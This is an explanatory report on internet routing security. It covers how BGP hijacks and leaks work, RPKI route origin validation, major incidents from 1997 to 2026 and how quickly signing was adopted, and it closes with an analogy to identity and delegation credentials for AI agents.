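# Why cryptographic routing identity took decades to adopt, and what that predicts for AI agents

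## What does routing identity prove, and what is the parallel question for AI agents?

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and no central authority directs traffic between them. The networks work out routes by telling each other which internet addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Engineers designed BGP in the early 1990s without any way to check those messages, so any network could claim any address, by mistake or on purpose. Networks now address this with the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a certificate system that ties blocks of addresses to the organisations that hold them. Proposals for this kind of cryptographic protection go back to the 1990s, but RPKI did not cover most routes until 2024.

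AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a person or organisation, for example by browsing, buying or calling other services. When one company's agent contacts another company's service, the service has to decide whom it is dealing with and how much to allow. Routing provides a long and well-measured record of what happens when credentials are added to a system already in use, though agents may not follow the same pattern.

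### Networks, prefixes and who pays whom

In BGP, a network run by one organisation is called an autonomous system (AS) and has a number. Google is AS 15169, and Boston University is AS 111. Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes, and the number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits its addresses share. For example, 203.0.113.0/24, a prefix reserved for documentation, fixes the first 24 of 32 bits and so covers the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A larger number after the slash means a smaller block, so a /25 is half of a /24 and a /26 is a quarter.

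The network that holds a prefix originates it by announcing it to its neighbours. Each neighbour that uses the route adds its own AS number to the front of the route's list of AS numbers and announces the result to others. In an example from Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?*, the list becomes 3356, 6167, 22394. From right to left, these are the Verizon Wireless network that originated the route, a second Verizon Wireless network, and the large carrier Level 3. BGP itself does not prevent a network from sending a false list.

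Commercial relationships determine which routes a network announces to its neighbours. A customer network pays its provider to carry traffic in both directions, while two peers exchange traffic free of charge. Since no network wants to carry traffic without being paid, the rule of thumb in Goldberg's account is that a network announces a route to a neighbour only if the neighbour is a paying customer, the prefix is the network's own, or the route runs through one of its customers. A small network with two providers should therefore never pass one provider's routes to the other. Doing so causes a route leak, in which a genuine route reaches neighbours that should not have received it.

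Routers also need a rule for overlapping blocks. In Goldberg's example, Google's /24 lies inside Level 3's much larger /8. A router that followed the larger block would send packets meant for Google to Level 3, so routers always follow the longest prefix that contains the destination address. They consider path length and price only when choosing between routes to the same prefix.

Hijackers benefit from the same rule. In a hijack, a network announces a prefix it has no right to originate. If the hijacker announces exactly the victim's prefix, the false route competes with the true one, and traffic splits according to which is closer or cheaper for each network. If the hijacker announces a smaller piece of the prefix, the false route has no competitor, and almost all the traffic for that piece can go to the wrong place. Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline this way in 2008.

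### One signed record and three announcements

RPKI lets the holder of a prefix publish a route origin authorization (ROA), a signed record that names the AS allowed to originate the prefix and can set a maximum prefix length. *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)* (Snijders, 2024), the current standard for the format, gives the example of 203.0.113.0/24 with a maximum length of 26. The AS named in that ROA may announce the whole /24, either of its /25s or any of its four /26s, but no smaller blocks. If a ROA sets no maximum length, the AS may announce only the exact prefix.

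Suppose the holder runs AS 64496, signs this ROA for its own network, and announces only the /24 and its upper half, 203.0.113.128/25. Other networks can now use route origin validation (ROV) to check announcements against ROAs and, if they enforce it, drop the invalid ones. Under *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013), a ROA covers an announcement if the announced prefix equals the ROA's prefix or lies inside it. The ROA matches if the origin AS also agrees and the announced prefix is no longer than the ROA's maximum length. A route is valid if at least one ROA matches it, invalid if at least one covers it but none matches, and "not found" if none covers it.

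| Prefix announced | Origin | Result of the comparison | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.128/25 | AS 64496 | The ROA covers it, the AS agrees, and 25 is within the maximum of 26 | Valid |
| 203.0.113.0/26 | AS 64511 | The ROA covers it, but the AS is the wrong one | Invalid |
| 198.51.100.0/24 | AS 64500 | No ROA covers it | Not found |

The holder can fall foul of its own record. If AS 64496 announced 203.0.113.0/27, that route would be invalid too, because 27 exceeds 26. (Most networks ignore IPv4 prefixes longer than /24 in any case, so real incidents involve bigger blocks, but the arithmetic is the same.)

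The operator decides what a router then does. Mohapatra and colleagues forbid router software to exclude a route because of its validation state unless someone has configured it to do so. NIST's *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, says operators can tag routes only for diagnosis, prefer valid routes, or reject invalid ones, and it recommends rejecting them.

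A valid route competes with other routes as usual, on length and price. *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Bush, 2014) explains why giving an invalid route a low preference is not enough. Suppose a network keeps the invalid route to 203.0.113.0/26 but gives it the lowest possible preference. Routers use preference only to choose between routes to the same prefix, and there is no other route to that /26, so packets for those 64 addresses still go to AS 64511. If the router drops the invalid route, it uses the holder's /24 instead.

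The route to 198.51.100.0/24 could be a hijack or an ordinary announcement from a company that has never signed anything, and the check cannot distinguish the two. Huston and Michaelson (2012) therefore concluded that such routes "cannot be reliably classified" as invalid during partial deployment, when some parties sign or check and others do neither. On 14 February 2026, the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia Pacific, counted 1,033,567 entries in the global table, of which 417,761 had no ROA. A second APNIC count that month, in *Routing security in APAC* (2026), put the share at 37.7%. A network that refused unsigned routes would lose about two in every five routes, nearly all of them presumably legitimate.

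In 2014 Bush advised operators to keep using such routes "for a long time", and they still do. James Bensley, writing on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2026), thought that rejecting them was years away, because more than 95% of prefixes would first need a ROA. Until then, checking protects only holders that have signed, and only at networks whose traffic passes through a network that checks.

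### From the registry to the router

A ROA is valid only if its signer has the right to the addresses. RPKI establishes that right by following the chain of organisations that allocate address space. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority allocates large blocks to five regional internet registries, including RIPE in Europe and ARIN in North America. The registries allocate smaller blocks to internet providers and companies, some of which allocate parts of their blocks to their own customers. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) describes an architecture in which a certificate accompanies each allocation.

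For the example prefix, the registry signs a certificate that binds the holder's public key to 203.0.113.0/24. The holder uses the matching private key to sign another certificate for a single-use key, then signs the ROA with that single-use key. Anyone checking the ROA verifies each signature back up the chain and confirms that the certificate covers the ROA's addresses. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a root key that the checker has already chosen to trust. Each of the five registries maintains its own root, though NIST notes that there would ideally be one for the whole internet. To withdraw a ROA, the holder revokes the single-use key's certificate.

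Many holders never handle a key. Registries commonly offer a hosted service in which they keep the keys and do the signing on their own servers.

A separate server, the cache, does this cryptography instead of the routers. It downloads the published certificates and ROAs, verifies them and reduces them to a plain list of prefixes, maximum lengths and AS numbers. The router fetches the list and checks announcements against it. *Are We There Yet?*, by Gilad, Cohen and colleagues, points out that networks can therefore enforce validation without changing their router hardware or the way routers handle BGP messages. Bush recommends that operators who rely on the data synchronise their caches at least every four to six hours.

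This arrangement requires the router to trust the cache, because the router cannot verify the list. Attackers can also target the records themselves. Signatures make it possible to detect an altered ROA but not a deleted one, so each certificate holder also publishes a signed inventory of what it has issued (Schulmann and Vogel, 2025, *Pruning the Tree*). Mohapatra and colleagues warn that an attacker who inserted or removed records could make a legitimate route invalid, and every network that enforces the check would then help cut the victim off.

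### What a valid route leaves open

A ROA establishes which AS may appear at the right-hand end of the list, but not whether that AS sent the announcement. If the hijacker adds one number to the invalid announcement of 203.0.113.0/26, the list becomes 64511, 64496. The origin now matches the ROA and the prefix length of 26 is within the maximum, so every network that checks will class the route as valid. Yet AS 64496 never announced that /26, and the two networks may not be connected. Since there is no genuine route to the /26, the hijacker receives its traffic.

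The generous maximum length made this easy. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that holders list only the prefixes they actually announce. If the ROA had listed only the /24 and 203.0.113.128/25, the forged /26 would have been invalid. The hijacker would have had to forge one of the listed prefixes and compete with the real route, using a path one step longer. In measurements from June 2017, 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length longer than the prefix itself, and 84% of those were open to the attack. A tighter ROA reduces the damage from a forged origin but does not prevent the forgery.

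Route leaks usually get past the check as well, because a leaked route has its true origin. Even a true path is only an announcement, and Bush notes that traffic may not follow the path that BGP advertises. A network with every right to a prefix can still drop or read the packets that reach it. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest thinking of their mechanism "more as a protection against misconfiguration" than as security in the strong sense. Path validation, which checks the whole chain of networks in a route rather than only its origin, would address some of these limits, but its adoption has been even slower.

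RPKI also deliberately leaves out names, and its certificates do not vouch for who the holder is. Lepinski and Kent reasoned that verifying legal identity is not a registry's job, and that sparing a registry the cost and liability would make it more willing to issue certificates. Snijders describes the outcome as authorization without authentication. "Routing identity" is therefore a loose term. The certificate proves that whoever controls a certain key also holds certain addresses.

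### The question for agents

A bank might offer its customers a travel assistant run by a software company. A customer asks for a hotel room in Lisbon for at most €150 a night, and the assistant, an AI agent, calls a hotel chain's booking service. The software company is the agent operator because it runs the agent and controls its keys. The customer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The hotel chain receives a request from software and may never have dealt with the software company or the customer.

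For the hotel, the agent's identity means who runs it. If the hotel can establish that the request came from the software company, it knows whom to block or pursue when something goes wrong. Authorization concerns what the agent may do. For example, it may be allowed to book a room at up to €150, but not to cancel the customer's other reservations or look through past stays. In delegation, a principal passes limited authority to an agent, or one agent passes it to another. The hotel needs to know that the permission began with the customer and remained valid at each step.

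Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The software company can prove that the request came from it even if the customer never asked for a room. A thief can present a permission that the customer granted to a different agent. A permission may also be genuine and held by the right agent, but worthless because the person who granted it had no authority over the account.

A ROA provides authorization, and the certificates behind it provide a chain of delegation, but neither establishes identity. Routing also has something close to a hired agent. In their guidance on maximum lengths, Gilad and colleagues describe a company that pays a specialist to absorb denial-of-service attacks. During an attack, the specialist announces some of the company's addresses from its own AS, draws in the traffic, cleans it and sends it back. ROAs spread too slowly for the company to sign one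 in an emergency, so it has to authorize the specialist well in advance. While that permission is unused, a hijacker can exploit it by forging the specialist's AS number. A customer who gives an AI agent standing permission to spend takes a similar risk.

The analogy is limited even at this level. A ROA authorizes one kind of act, and a handful of registries can trace who was entitled to authorize it. Agents may book rooms, move money or fetch medical records, and the person entitled to give permission differs in each case. No registry grants the right to act for a bank's customer, so it remains an open question what a chain of agent credentials should start from. The protocols now competing to carry these credentials use different starting points.

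Valid credentials would not show that the agent had understood its instructions, either. It could have every permission it needed and still book the wrong week. The hotel would also receive requests without credentials, the equivalent of "not found" routes. As long as most agents had no credentials, refusing every unsigned request would turn away paying guests, so the hotel would probably accept these requests, much as routers still accept 198.51.100.0/24.

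## What did routing failures cost, and who paid?

The first big routing failure came on 25 April 1997, more than a decade before networks could sign their routes. That morning a customer of a US internet provider sent the provider's router, AS 7007, a copy of the whole routing table, some 23,000 routes. The provider did not filter the customer's announcements. According to the provider's account the next day, *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997), the router cut the routes into more than 73,000 smaller blocks and stripped out the lists of networks they had passed through, for reasons its engineers could not find. This made AS 7007 appear to be the origin of addresses all over the internet. Other routers used these smaller blocks over larger ones and sent AS 7007 traffic that it could not carry.

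The provider shut down its routing session with the carrier Sprint within 15 minutes and unplugged everything half an hour later, but Sprint's routers kept announcing the routes, and calls came in until 4:45 p.m. On the NANOG mailing list that day, Van Allen (1997) agreed with another operator that access lists at the backbone providers should, for the most part, have prevented the incident. A filter at the provider or at Sprint would have contained the error, but the networks that lost their traffic could do little except make phone calls.

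### YouTube, Pakistan Telecom and PCCW

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), the obvious method was an access list that blocked the site's addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead announced a route to 208.65.153.0/24, the block that contained YouTube's three web addresses, to attract its customers' traffic and discard it. YouTube announced only the larger 208.65.152.0/22, and routers prefer the more specific route, so they would choose the false one wherever it spread.

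The false route was meant only for Pakistan, but at 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom also sent it to PCCW, the Hong Kong carrier that connected the company to the rest of the world. PCCW passed the route on, and it spread in less than three minutes. Martin Brown of the measurement firm Renesys estimated in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* that a little over two-thirds of the internet received it.

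YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. At 20:07 it announced the same /24, and networks closer to YouTube than to Pakistan switched back to its route. At 20:18 it announced the two /25s inside that block. These should have replaced the false route everywhere, but few networks accept blocks that small. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reports that 105 of the networks that feed the registry's route collectors had a route to the /24, but only 21 had one to a /25. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

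PCCW could have stopped it at 18:47 with a prefix filter. A carrier that filters keeps a list of the address blocks (prefixes) each customer may announce, including those of the customer's own customers, and discards any other announcement. Some carriers had done this since the late 1990s. By Brown's count, Pakistan Telecom announced fewer than 1,000 prefixes in total, so the list would have been manageable. Balakrishnan says in a handout for MIT students that PCCW should have known what was on it.

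No other carrier could have stopped the false route this way. Filters of this kind work on links to customers, who announce a limited set of address blocks, but not on links to peers and providers, which may legitimately pass on hundreds of thousands of routes. Once PCCW had accepted the false route, its neighbours had no list to compare it with. YouTube would have lost its traffic even if it had filtered its own neighbours perfectly.

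PCCW had little to gain from filtering. It would have had to keep a list of address blocks for every customer and update it whenever a customer acquired a new block or a new customer of its own. Goldberg calls these incentives "lopsided", because a carrier that filters mainly protects the rest of the internet from its own customers. PCCW did have some stake, since its other customers also lost YouTube. But most rival carriers lost it that evening too, so those customers had no obvious reason to leave.

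Filtering also carries risks. Five days after the hijack, Ulevitch wrote in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* (2008) that YouTube's own providers seemed to have rejected its emergency /24, and he blamed filters that listed exact prefix sizes. McPherson (2008) replied that ordinary route selection explained what Ulevitch had seen. Brown's log supports McPherson's explanation, because several large carriers dropped the false route within seconds of YouTube's announcement to its providers. Still, an outdated filter can block a legitimate route from a carrier's paying customer.

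Origin validation would have made PCCW's choice matter less. With a ROA for YouTube's /22, any network could have rejected the false route, whichever neighbour it came from. But YouTube could not have signed a ROA in 2008. According to RIPE NCC's report, its members were still discussing whether to introduce certificates for addresses.

### Failures that took other routes

For 18 minutes on 8 April 2010, China Telecom announced about 15% of the internet's prefixes as its own. Goldberg knows of no evidence that this was deliberate. Users noticed little, because other China Telecom routers still had correct routes and passed the traffic on to its destination. The harm was that China Telecom could have read or altered any unencrypted traffic that came through its network. Goldberg traces one false route, to a Verizon Wireless block, which reached AT&T over a link between peers, where prefix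 filters do not help. AT&T would have caught it with origin validation if Verizon had issued a ROA.

On 6 November 2012, a route leak cut off Google in parts of Asia. Moratel, an Indonesian provider, passed its route to Google up to its own provider, again PCCW. Carriers commonly prefer routes through customers, because customers pay for the traffic, so PCCW's routers switched from their direct route to Google to the one through Moratel. The extra traffic knocked out parts of Moratel's network and made Google unreachable from PCCW and some neighbouring networks. Like most leaks, this one would have passed origin validation, but a prefix filter at PCCW would have stopped it, as it would have in 2008.

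The cost of outages on this scale is hard to estimate because it is spread over millions of people, but losses from theft are easier to measure. In 2018 attackers hijacked addresses belonging to Amazon's domain name service and answered queries for myetherwallet.com, a cryptocurrency wallet site, with the address of a fake site. Browsers warned that the site's certificate was not valid, but many users clicked past the warning. Madory (2023), in *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, puts the loss at $17 million, though that may be everything in the thief's wallet, not just the proceeds of this attack. The false routes had the wrong origin, so ROAs from Amazon and checks by the carriers would have blocked them. The thieves could then have forged the origin too, as attackers did in 2022 when they hijacked Amazon's addresses to rob the cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge.

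Doug Madory of the network monitoring company Kentik also describes a June 2019 leak that signing failed to stop. The metals company Allegheny Technologies leaked thousands of routes from one of its providers to another, Verizon. Many of these routes covered smaller address blocks than the holders had authorized. Cloudflare had signed ROAs that made the leaked routes to its addresses invalid, but Verizon was not checking routes against ROAs.

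### What signing and checking changed by 2026

On 1 May 2025 Cox Communications, a large US provider, announced about 4,650 routes it should have kept internal, but hardly anyone noticed. According to APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), all but seven of the routes were invalid under published ROAs, so networks that checked rejected them. Cox had signed ROAs for about 95% of its own prefixes, and other networks' checks protected it from the consequences of its mistake.

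The YouTube episode was nearly repeated on 16 June 2026. India had ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram over exam fraud, and the Indian carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses. The routes leaked abroad, but Madory (2026) reports in *When Local Blocks Go Global* that the hijack of one of the main blocks at the start reached only 1.6% of the vantage points in Kentik's data. Telegram had signed ROAs for all its routes, and most international carriers rejected the false ones. But the drop from two-thirds to 1.6% overstates the benefit of this filtering. Rcom announced a block of the same size as Telegram's own, so the false route competed with a true one, whereas Pakistan Telecom's had no competitor.

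FLAG, which was Rcom's only transit provider, and the Indian networks Airtel and Tata Communications could still have kept the damage inside India by blocking the invalid routes, but none of them did. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, thinks an Rcom engineer pasted Telegram's prefixes into the wrong list. But Madory points out that when Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks, Rcom announced those too, which suggests that it meant to hijack the addresses but not to export the hijacked routes.

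Two months later, an attack got past origin validation. On 28 August 2026 someone announced 162.55.80.0/24, part of a /16 that belongs to the German hosting company Hetzner, through the Romanian host NexonHost. The announcement passed because the attacker had forged Hetzner's AS number as the origin and Hetzner's ROA allowed blocks as small as a /24. The addresses served software updates for Virtualizor, Softaculous's program for managing virtual servers. Within 33 minutes the attacker had a genuine web certificate for Softaculous's domains, because the certificate authority's checks followed the hijacked route.

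Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) estimates that about 72% of the networks it could observe sent their traffic to the attacker while the route was active. A malicious update reached what the company calls a handful of servers. One hosting firm found the update on 5 of its 34 machines.

Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* describes how several parties could have prevented the harm. NexonHost's transit provider accepted a route to a Hetzner address block from a customer that had no right to announce it. PCCW had made the same mistake 18 years earlier. A ROA authorizing only the /16 would have made the forged /24 announcement invalid. Softaculous could have signed its updates so that customers' servers would reject a false one however it arrived.

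In the table, "yes" assumes that the holder had signed a ROA and that other networks enforced it.

| Incident | Source of the false or leaked route | Who lost | Who could have contained it | Would origin validation have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | A US provider's faulty router | Networks across the internet | The provider or Sprint | Yes |
| YouTube, 2008 | Pakistan Telecom | YouTube and its users | PCCW | Yes |
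| China Telecom, 2010 | China Telecom | Holders and users of about 15% of prefixes | China Telecom; prefix filters could not help its peers | Yes |
| Google, 2012 | Moratel | Google, PCCW's customers, Moratel | PCCW | No, the origin was genuine |
| Amazon DNS, 2018 | Thieves | Users of MyEtherWallet | Carriers that accepted the route | Yes, unless the thieves forged the origin |
| Telegram, 2026 | Rcom | Telegram users in several countries | FLAG, Airtel and Tata | Yes, and it did at most carriers |
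| Virtualizor, 2026 | An unknown attacker, through NexonHost | Softaculous and some customers | The transit provider, or Hetzner with a tighter ROA | No, Hetzner's ROA allowed the route |

In most of these cases, the people who lost service or money had no control over the network that let the false route through. YouTube could not install a filter at PCCW, and a MyEtherWallet user had probably never heard of the carriers involved. But PCCW lost access to Google because it had no filter, and Softaculous could have protected its customers without anyone's help.

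### Did incidents lead networks to act?

Brown wrote on the day of the YouTube hijack that such events bring "renewed interest" in solutions, but signing rates show no matching surge. By Goldberg's figures, route origin authorizations (ROAs) covered about 4% of routes in 2014, after the AS 7007, YouTube, China Telecom and Moratel incidents. Coverage did not pass half until 2024.

This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. RPKI came into use only at the start of the 2010s, so nobody could have signed a ROA in response to AS 7007 or YouTube. Signing was possible by the time of the Moratel leak, but it would not have stopped the leak. The big rise in signing came in a decade when indiscriminate failures like AS 7007 were becoming rarer, so whatever caused the rise, its timing does not match that of the most famous disasters. Madory wrote in 2023 that there had been no large-scale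 leak with false origins for many years, and he credited better filtering at the central networks.

Individual victims responded, sometimes quickly. After an internet provider in Myanmar leaked a hijack of Twitter's addresses in February 2021, Twitter signed ROAs for all its routes. When a Russian network made the same mistake a year later, the damage was much smaller. Madory (2026) notes in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that Amazon's cloud division has cut back its very permissive ROAs to match its actual announcements since the Celer Bridge theft. Hetzner reduced the maximum length in its ROA from 24 to 16 within days of the Virtualizor attack. Each of these companies could act alone to protect its own addresses by changing its own records.

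Carriers that changed their practices because of harm to someone else are harder to find. The provider behind AS 7007 put filters on all its neighbours straight away, but it had also spent a day answering furious calls. PCCW's missing filter in 2012 suggests that the YouTube episode had not led it to check all its customers. In India, three months after the Telegram hijack, *Indian backbones need AS_PATH filters* (Bhatia, 2026) listed ongoing leaks in which small customers passed routes between Airtel and Tata. Bhatia estimated that a few lines of configuration, rejecting any customer's route that ran through another big Indian carrier, would end 90% of them.

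Attackers have adapted too. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign that began in June, when attackers announced 13 address blocks with false origins. From 19 July they kept the true origins and forged the rest of the path, which origin validation cannot detect. One snapshot showed 1,294 affected China Mobile prefixes.

Even victims do not always act if the losses are small. In 2014 an attacker used hijacks to take about $83,000 in rewards from Bitcoin miners, whose machines could not verify which mining pool they were talking to. Encrypted alternatives followed, but most miners kept the old protocol. According to Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, the industry treated the attack as "rare enough to live with", though Braiins has an interest in the matter because it runs a mining pool and promotes one of the alternatives. On 20 November 2026 the same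 kind of attack hit more than a thousand mining sites at once. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) put the diverted rewards for the whole campaign at less than $17,000, an average of under $17 a site.

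## How long did routing identity take to adopt?

In April 1997, the month of the AS 7007 failure, engineers at the US research company BBN began designing a cryptographic fix for BGP, with initial funding from the National Security Agency. *Securing the Border Gateway Protocol* (Kent, 2003) described the result, Secure BGP (S-BGP), as the only complete proposal then available. S-BGP would have proved far more than a ROA does, but networks eventually adopted only a much smaller part of the idea.

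### Secure BGP: a signature at every step

S-BGP relied on certificates issued along the chain of address allocation, as RPKI's are now, and on others for AS numbers and individual routers. Networks would use the certified keys to sign two kinds of statement, which *Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP)* (Kent, Lynn and colleagues, 2000) calls attestations. In an address attestation, the holder of a prefix names the networks that may originate it, much as in a ROA. In a route attestation, a router signs the route it is passing on, together with the AS number of the neighbour receiving it.

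Suppose AS 64496 announces 203.0.113.0/24 to AS 64500, which passes the route to AS 64505. A router in AS 64496 signs a statement that names AS 64500 as the next network. A router in AS 64500 then signs the path so far and names AS 64505. Before using the route, AS 64505 checks both signatures and the address attestation. A hijacker at AS 64511 could not add 64496 to the end of its own path, because it would need a signature from AS 64496 that named AS 64511. That trick still defeats origin validation. Route leaks would still have passed these checks, since every network in a leak does send the route on.

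All this signing required a lot of processing time and memory. Kent and colleagues tested S-BGP on a research network by replaying recorded BGP traffic. Signatures for a single neighbour took a 200 MHz processor about 140 minutes a day, and the security data took up 60 megabytes, three times as much as BGP's own data. By 2003 Kent estimated that signatures would need 30 to 35 megabytes per neighbour, so a router at a busy exchange point might need up to a gigabyte of memory. Most routers then in use could hold no more than 128 or 256 megabytes, and Kent concluded they could not support full deployment.

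Surges in routing updates were another worry. The designers had assumed that updates would peak at about ten times the average rate, but later data suggested 200 times. On the NANOG mailing list in March 2003, Avi Freedman found it ironic that he had seen no real analysis of what a security protocol would do to router processors during an attack.

S-BGP also offered little to a network that adopted it alone. The 2000 paper predicted that signatures would pass intact through networks that did not use S-BGP. Three years later, Kent thought those networks would probably lack the memory to store the signatures, and he recommended deployment only among adjacent networks. Each adopter would also have had to convert all its border routers at once.

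### Secure Origin BGP: a map of real links

In October 2002, a group mostly from the router maker Cisco responded with a lighter design, *Secure Origin BGP (soBGP)* (Ng, 2002). White, one of the designers, describes its main certificates: one ties an AS number to a public key, another authorizes an AS to announce a block of addresses, and a third lists the networks an AS connects to. Other networks combine these lists into a map of the internet and accept a path only if each pair of neighbours on it has listed each other.

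If AS 64511 claimed a direct link to AS 64496, the map would expose the claim as false, because AS 64496 would not have listed AS 64511. But a hijacker could still invent a path that the route had never travelled, as long as every link in it was real. This guarantee was weaker, but routers would not have to sign anything when a route changed. A network could keep its private key on one secure machine, even an offline one, and let a separate server check the certificates.

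soBGP also had no firm answer to the question of who holds an address block. No certificate system for addresses existed yet, and it was unclear whether the registries would run one. The designers proposed a web of trust instead, in which a few well-known companies, such as backbone carriers and Verisign, would vouch for other networks' keys. Geoff Huston of APNIC, in a survey for The Internet Protocol Journal (2022), calls the lack of an established starting point for trust a significant deficiency.

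The two camps criticised each other's designs in Computerworld's *Alternatives address BGP problems* (2003). Fred Baker of Cisco objected that S-BGP would prevent a provider from accepting one prefix from a neighbour while refusing another. Kent countered that soBGP allowed so many options that different networks' versions might not work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, was trying to mediate.

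Neither design was adopted. Zhao argues in *The Performance Impact of BGP Security* that performance overhead kept such protocols out of real networks. That fits S-BGP well, but soBGP was designed to have low overhead and wasn't adopted either. Huston thinks soBGP's development most likely stopped because too few operators wanted it.

### The retreat to origins

The IETF set up a working group in 2002 to agree on what routing security should achieve. The group closed in 2009, still divided over how far to protect the path, and never published its requirements for BGP. A second group, formed in 2006, was supposed to build on those requirements. It started with route origins because there was no agreement on paths, and its mandate also barred it from changing BGP.

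In 1998 four engineers had already proposed checking only the origin. They wanted to publish each prefix's authorized origins in the domain name system, where routers could look them up. The new group combined this limited goal with certificates like S-BGP's, and used ROAs in place of address attestations. It left out route attestations, so routers had to do almost no cryptography.

The IETF published the RPKI architecture by Lepinski and Kent in 2012, and the rules for comparing announcements with ROAs the following year. The working group had resumed work on path validation in 2011. Its standard, BGPsec, came out in 2017 and closely resembles S-BGP. Each network signs the route it received, including the earlier signatures, along with the number of the next network.

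BGPsec works only if every network along the path uses it. If AS 64500 in the earlier example does not, the signatures are lost there, and AS 64505 receives an ordinary BGP route even though both it and AS 64496 have adopted BGPsec. Huston considers this the main obstacle. BGPsec also requires routers to hold private keys and sign announcements in real time, and it does not stop route leaks. Nine years after BGPsec was published, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) quotes an assessment that it remains "essentially undeployed". ASPA, a newer record in which a network lists its upstream providers, revives soBGP's approach and has only begun to spread.

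### From 2% of routes to two-thirds

Signing began slowly. In *Measuring BGP Route Origin Registration and Validation*, Iamartino, Pelsser and Bush compared archived ROAs with the routes visible at a London internet exchange. ROAs covered 2.05% of prefixes in June 2012 and 5.41% in August 2014, somewhat above Goldberg's figure of about 4% for that year. Gilad, Cohen and colleagues put the share at 6.5% in *Are We There Yet?* (2017).

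Growth then sped up. By April 2023, according to ARIN, 38.2% of announced address resources worldwide were valid. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that, by NIST's count, a majority of IPv4 routes had ROAs on 1 May 2024. IPv6 had passed that mark in late 2023.

NIST's IPv4 figure rose from 54.2% in December 2024 to 57.3% in September 2025, and Gorman asked in *Routing Security Update* (2025) whether a plateau was on the horizon. The figure was still rising the following spring, when Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) put it at 61.7%. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China then signed most of its routes, raising its coverage from 4% in April 2026 to 81% in July. This helped lift coverage in the Asia Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

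| Date | Share | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 2.05% | Prefixes with a ROA, seen from London | Iamartino and colleagues |
| August 2014 | 5.41% | The same | Iamartino and colleagues |
| 2017 | 6.5% | Prefixes with a ROA | Gilad, Cohen and colleagues |
| April 2023 | 38.2% | Valid address resources | ARIN |
| 1 May 2024 | Just over 50% | IPv4 routes with a ROA (NIST) | Madory |
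| February 2026 | 60.3% | Valid IPv4 routes | APNIC |
| 1 April 2026 | 61.7% | Valid IPv4 routes (NIST) | Gorman |
| 26 July 2026 | 67.16% | IPv4 and IPv6 prefixes with a ROA (Hurricane Electric) | Ipregistry |

### Why the percentages differ

The figures in the last two rows are closer than they look. The network company Hurricane Electric combines IPv4 with IPv6, where signing is more common, and its July figure for IPv4 alone was 65.58%. Much of China's signing also took place between the two dates. A count of covered routes includes the invalid ones. In APNIC's February figures, 2.0% of IPv4 routes were invalid, so ROAs covered 62.3%.

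Counting addresses instead of routes gives a different result, because a route to a /16 and a route to a /24 each count once, although the /16 contains 256 times as many addresses. If a company splits one signed /16 into 256 signed /24 announcements, the share of signed routes rises, but no more addresses are protected. APNIC Labs' *ROA data by Country (%)* (2025) therefore offers both measures.

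Some statistics also leave out holders that cannot create ROAs. In April 2023, ARIN reported that 28.91% of the routes to its IPv4 addresses were valid, while 45.3% of its eligible announced resources were valid. The higher figure covers only resources whose holders had signed an agreement with the registry. Weighting by traffic also gives a higher figure, because the large content companies and consumer internet providers created ROAs early. In 2024, when half of IPv4 routes had ROAs, 70.3% of the traffic in Kentik's data went to valid routes.

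The number of ROAs is a poor measure of coverage, because one ROA can list many prefixes. Job Snijders's annual review for APNIC (2026) found that the number of ROAs grew by 23% in 2025, while the IPv4 addresses they covered grew by 10%. ROAs from RIPE NCC's hosted service contained 6.6 prefixes on average, while ARIN's contained 1.1. During China's expansion, a single ROA grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

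Coverage can fall even when no holder has withdrawn a ROA. In late 2012 it dropped from 2.50% to 1.41% in a month because nearly all the records from LACNIC, the Latin American registry, had disappeared. Iamartino and colleagues think the registry's root certificate had expired. In July 2026 Hurricane Electric's percentage slipped because the routing table had grown by 29,000 prefixes, while the number of signed prefixes had grown by only about 15,000.

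### Counting the networks that check

Signing is easier to measure than checking. ROAs are public, so anyone can download them and compare them with the routing table. Checking is a setting inside a network's routers, and operators don't have to disclose it. Chung (2026) calls measuring signing relatively "straightforward" and measuring filtering "not straightforward".

One approach is to collect operators' own statements from blog posts, mailing lists and a shared spreadsheet. Another is to test connections from inside a network. Cloudflare runs a page that makes a visitor's browser contact two addresses, one with a valid route and one with an invalid route. If only the address with the valid route responds, some network along the way has probably rejected the invalid route.

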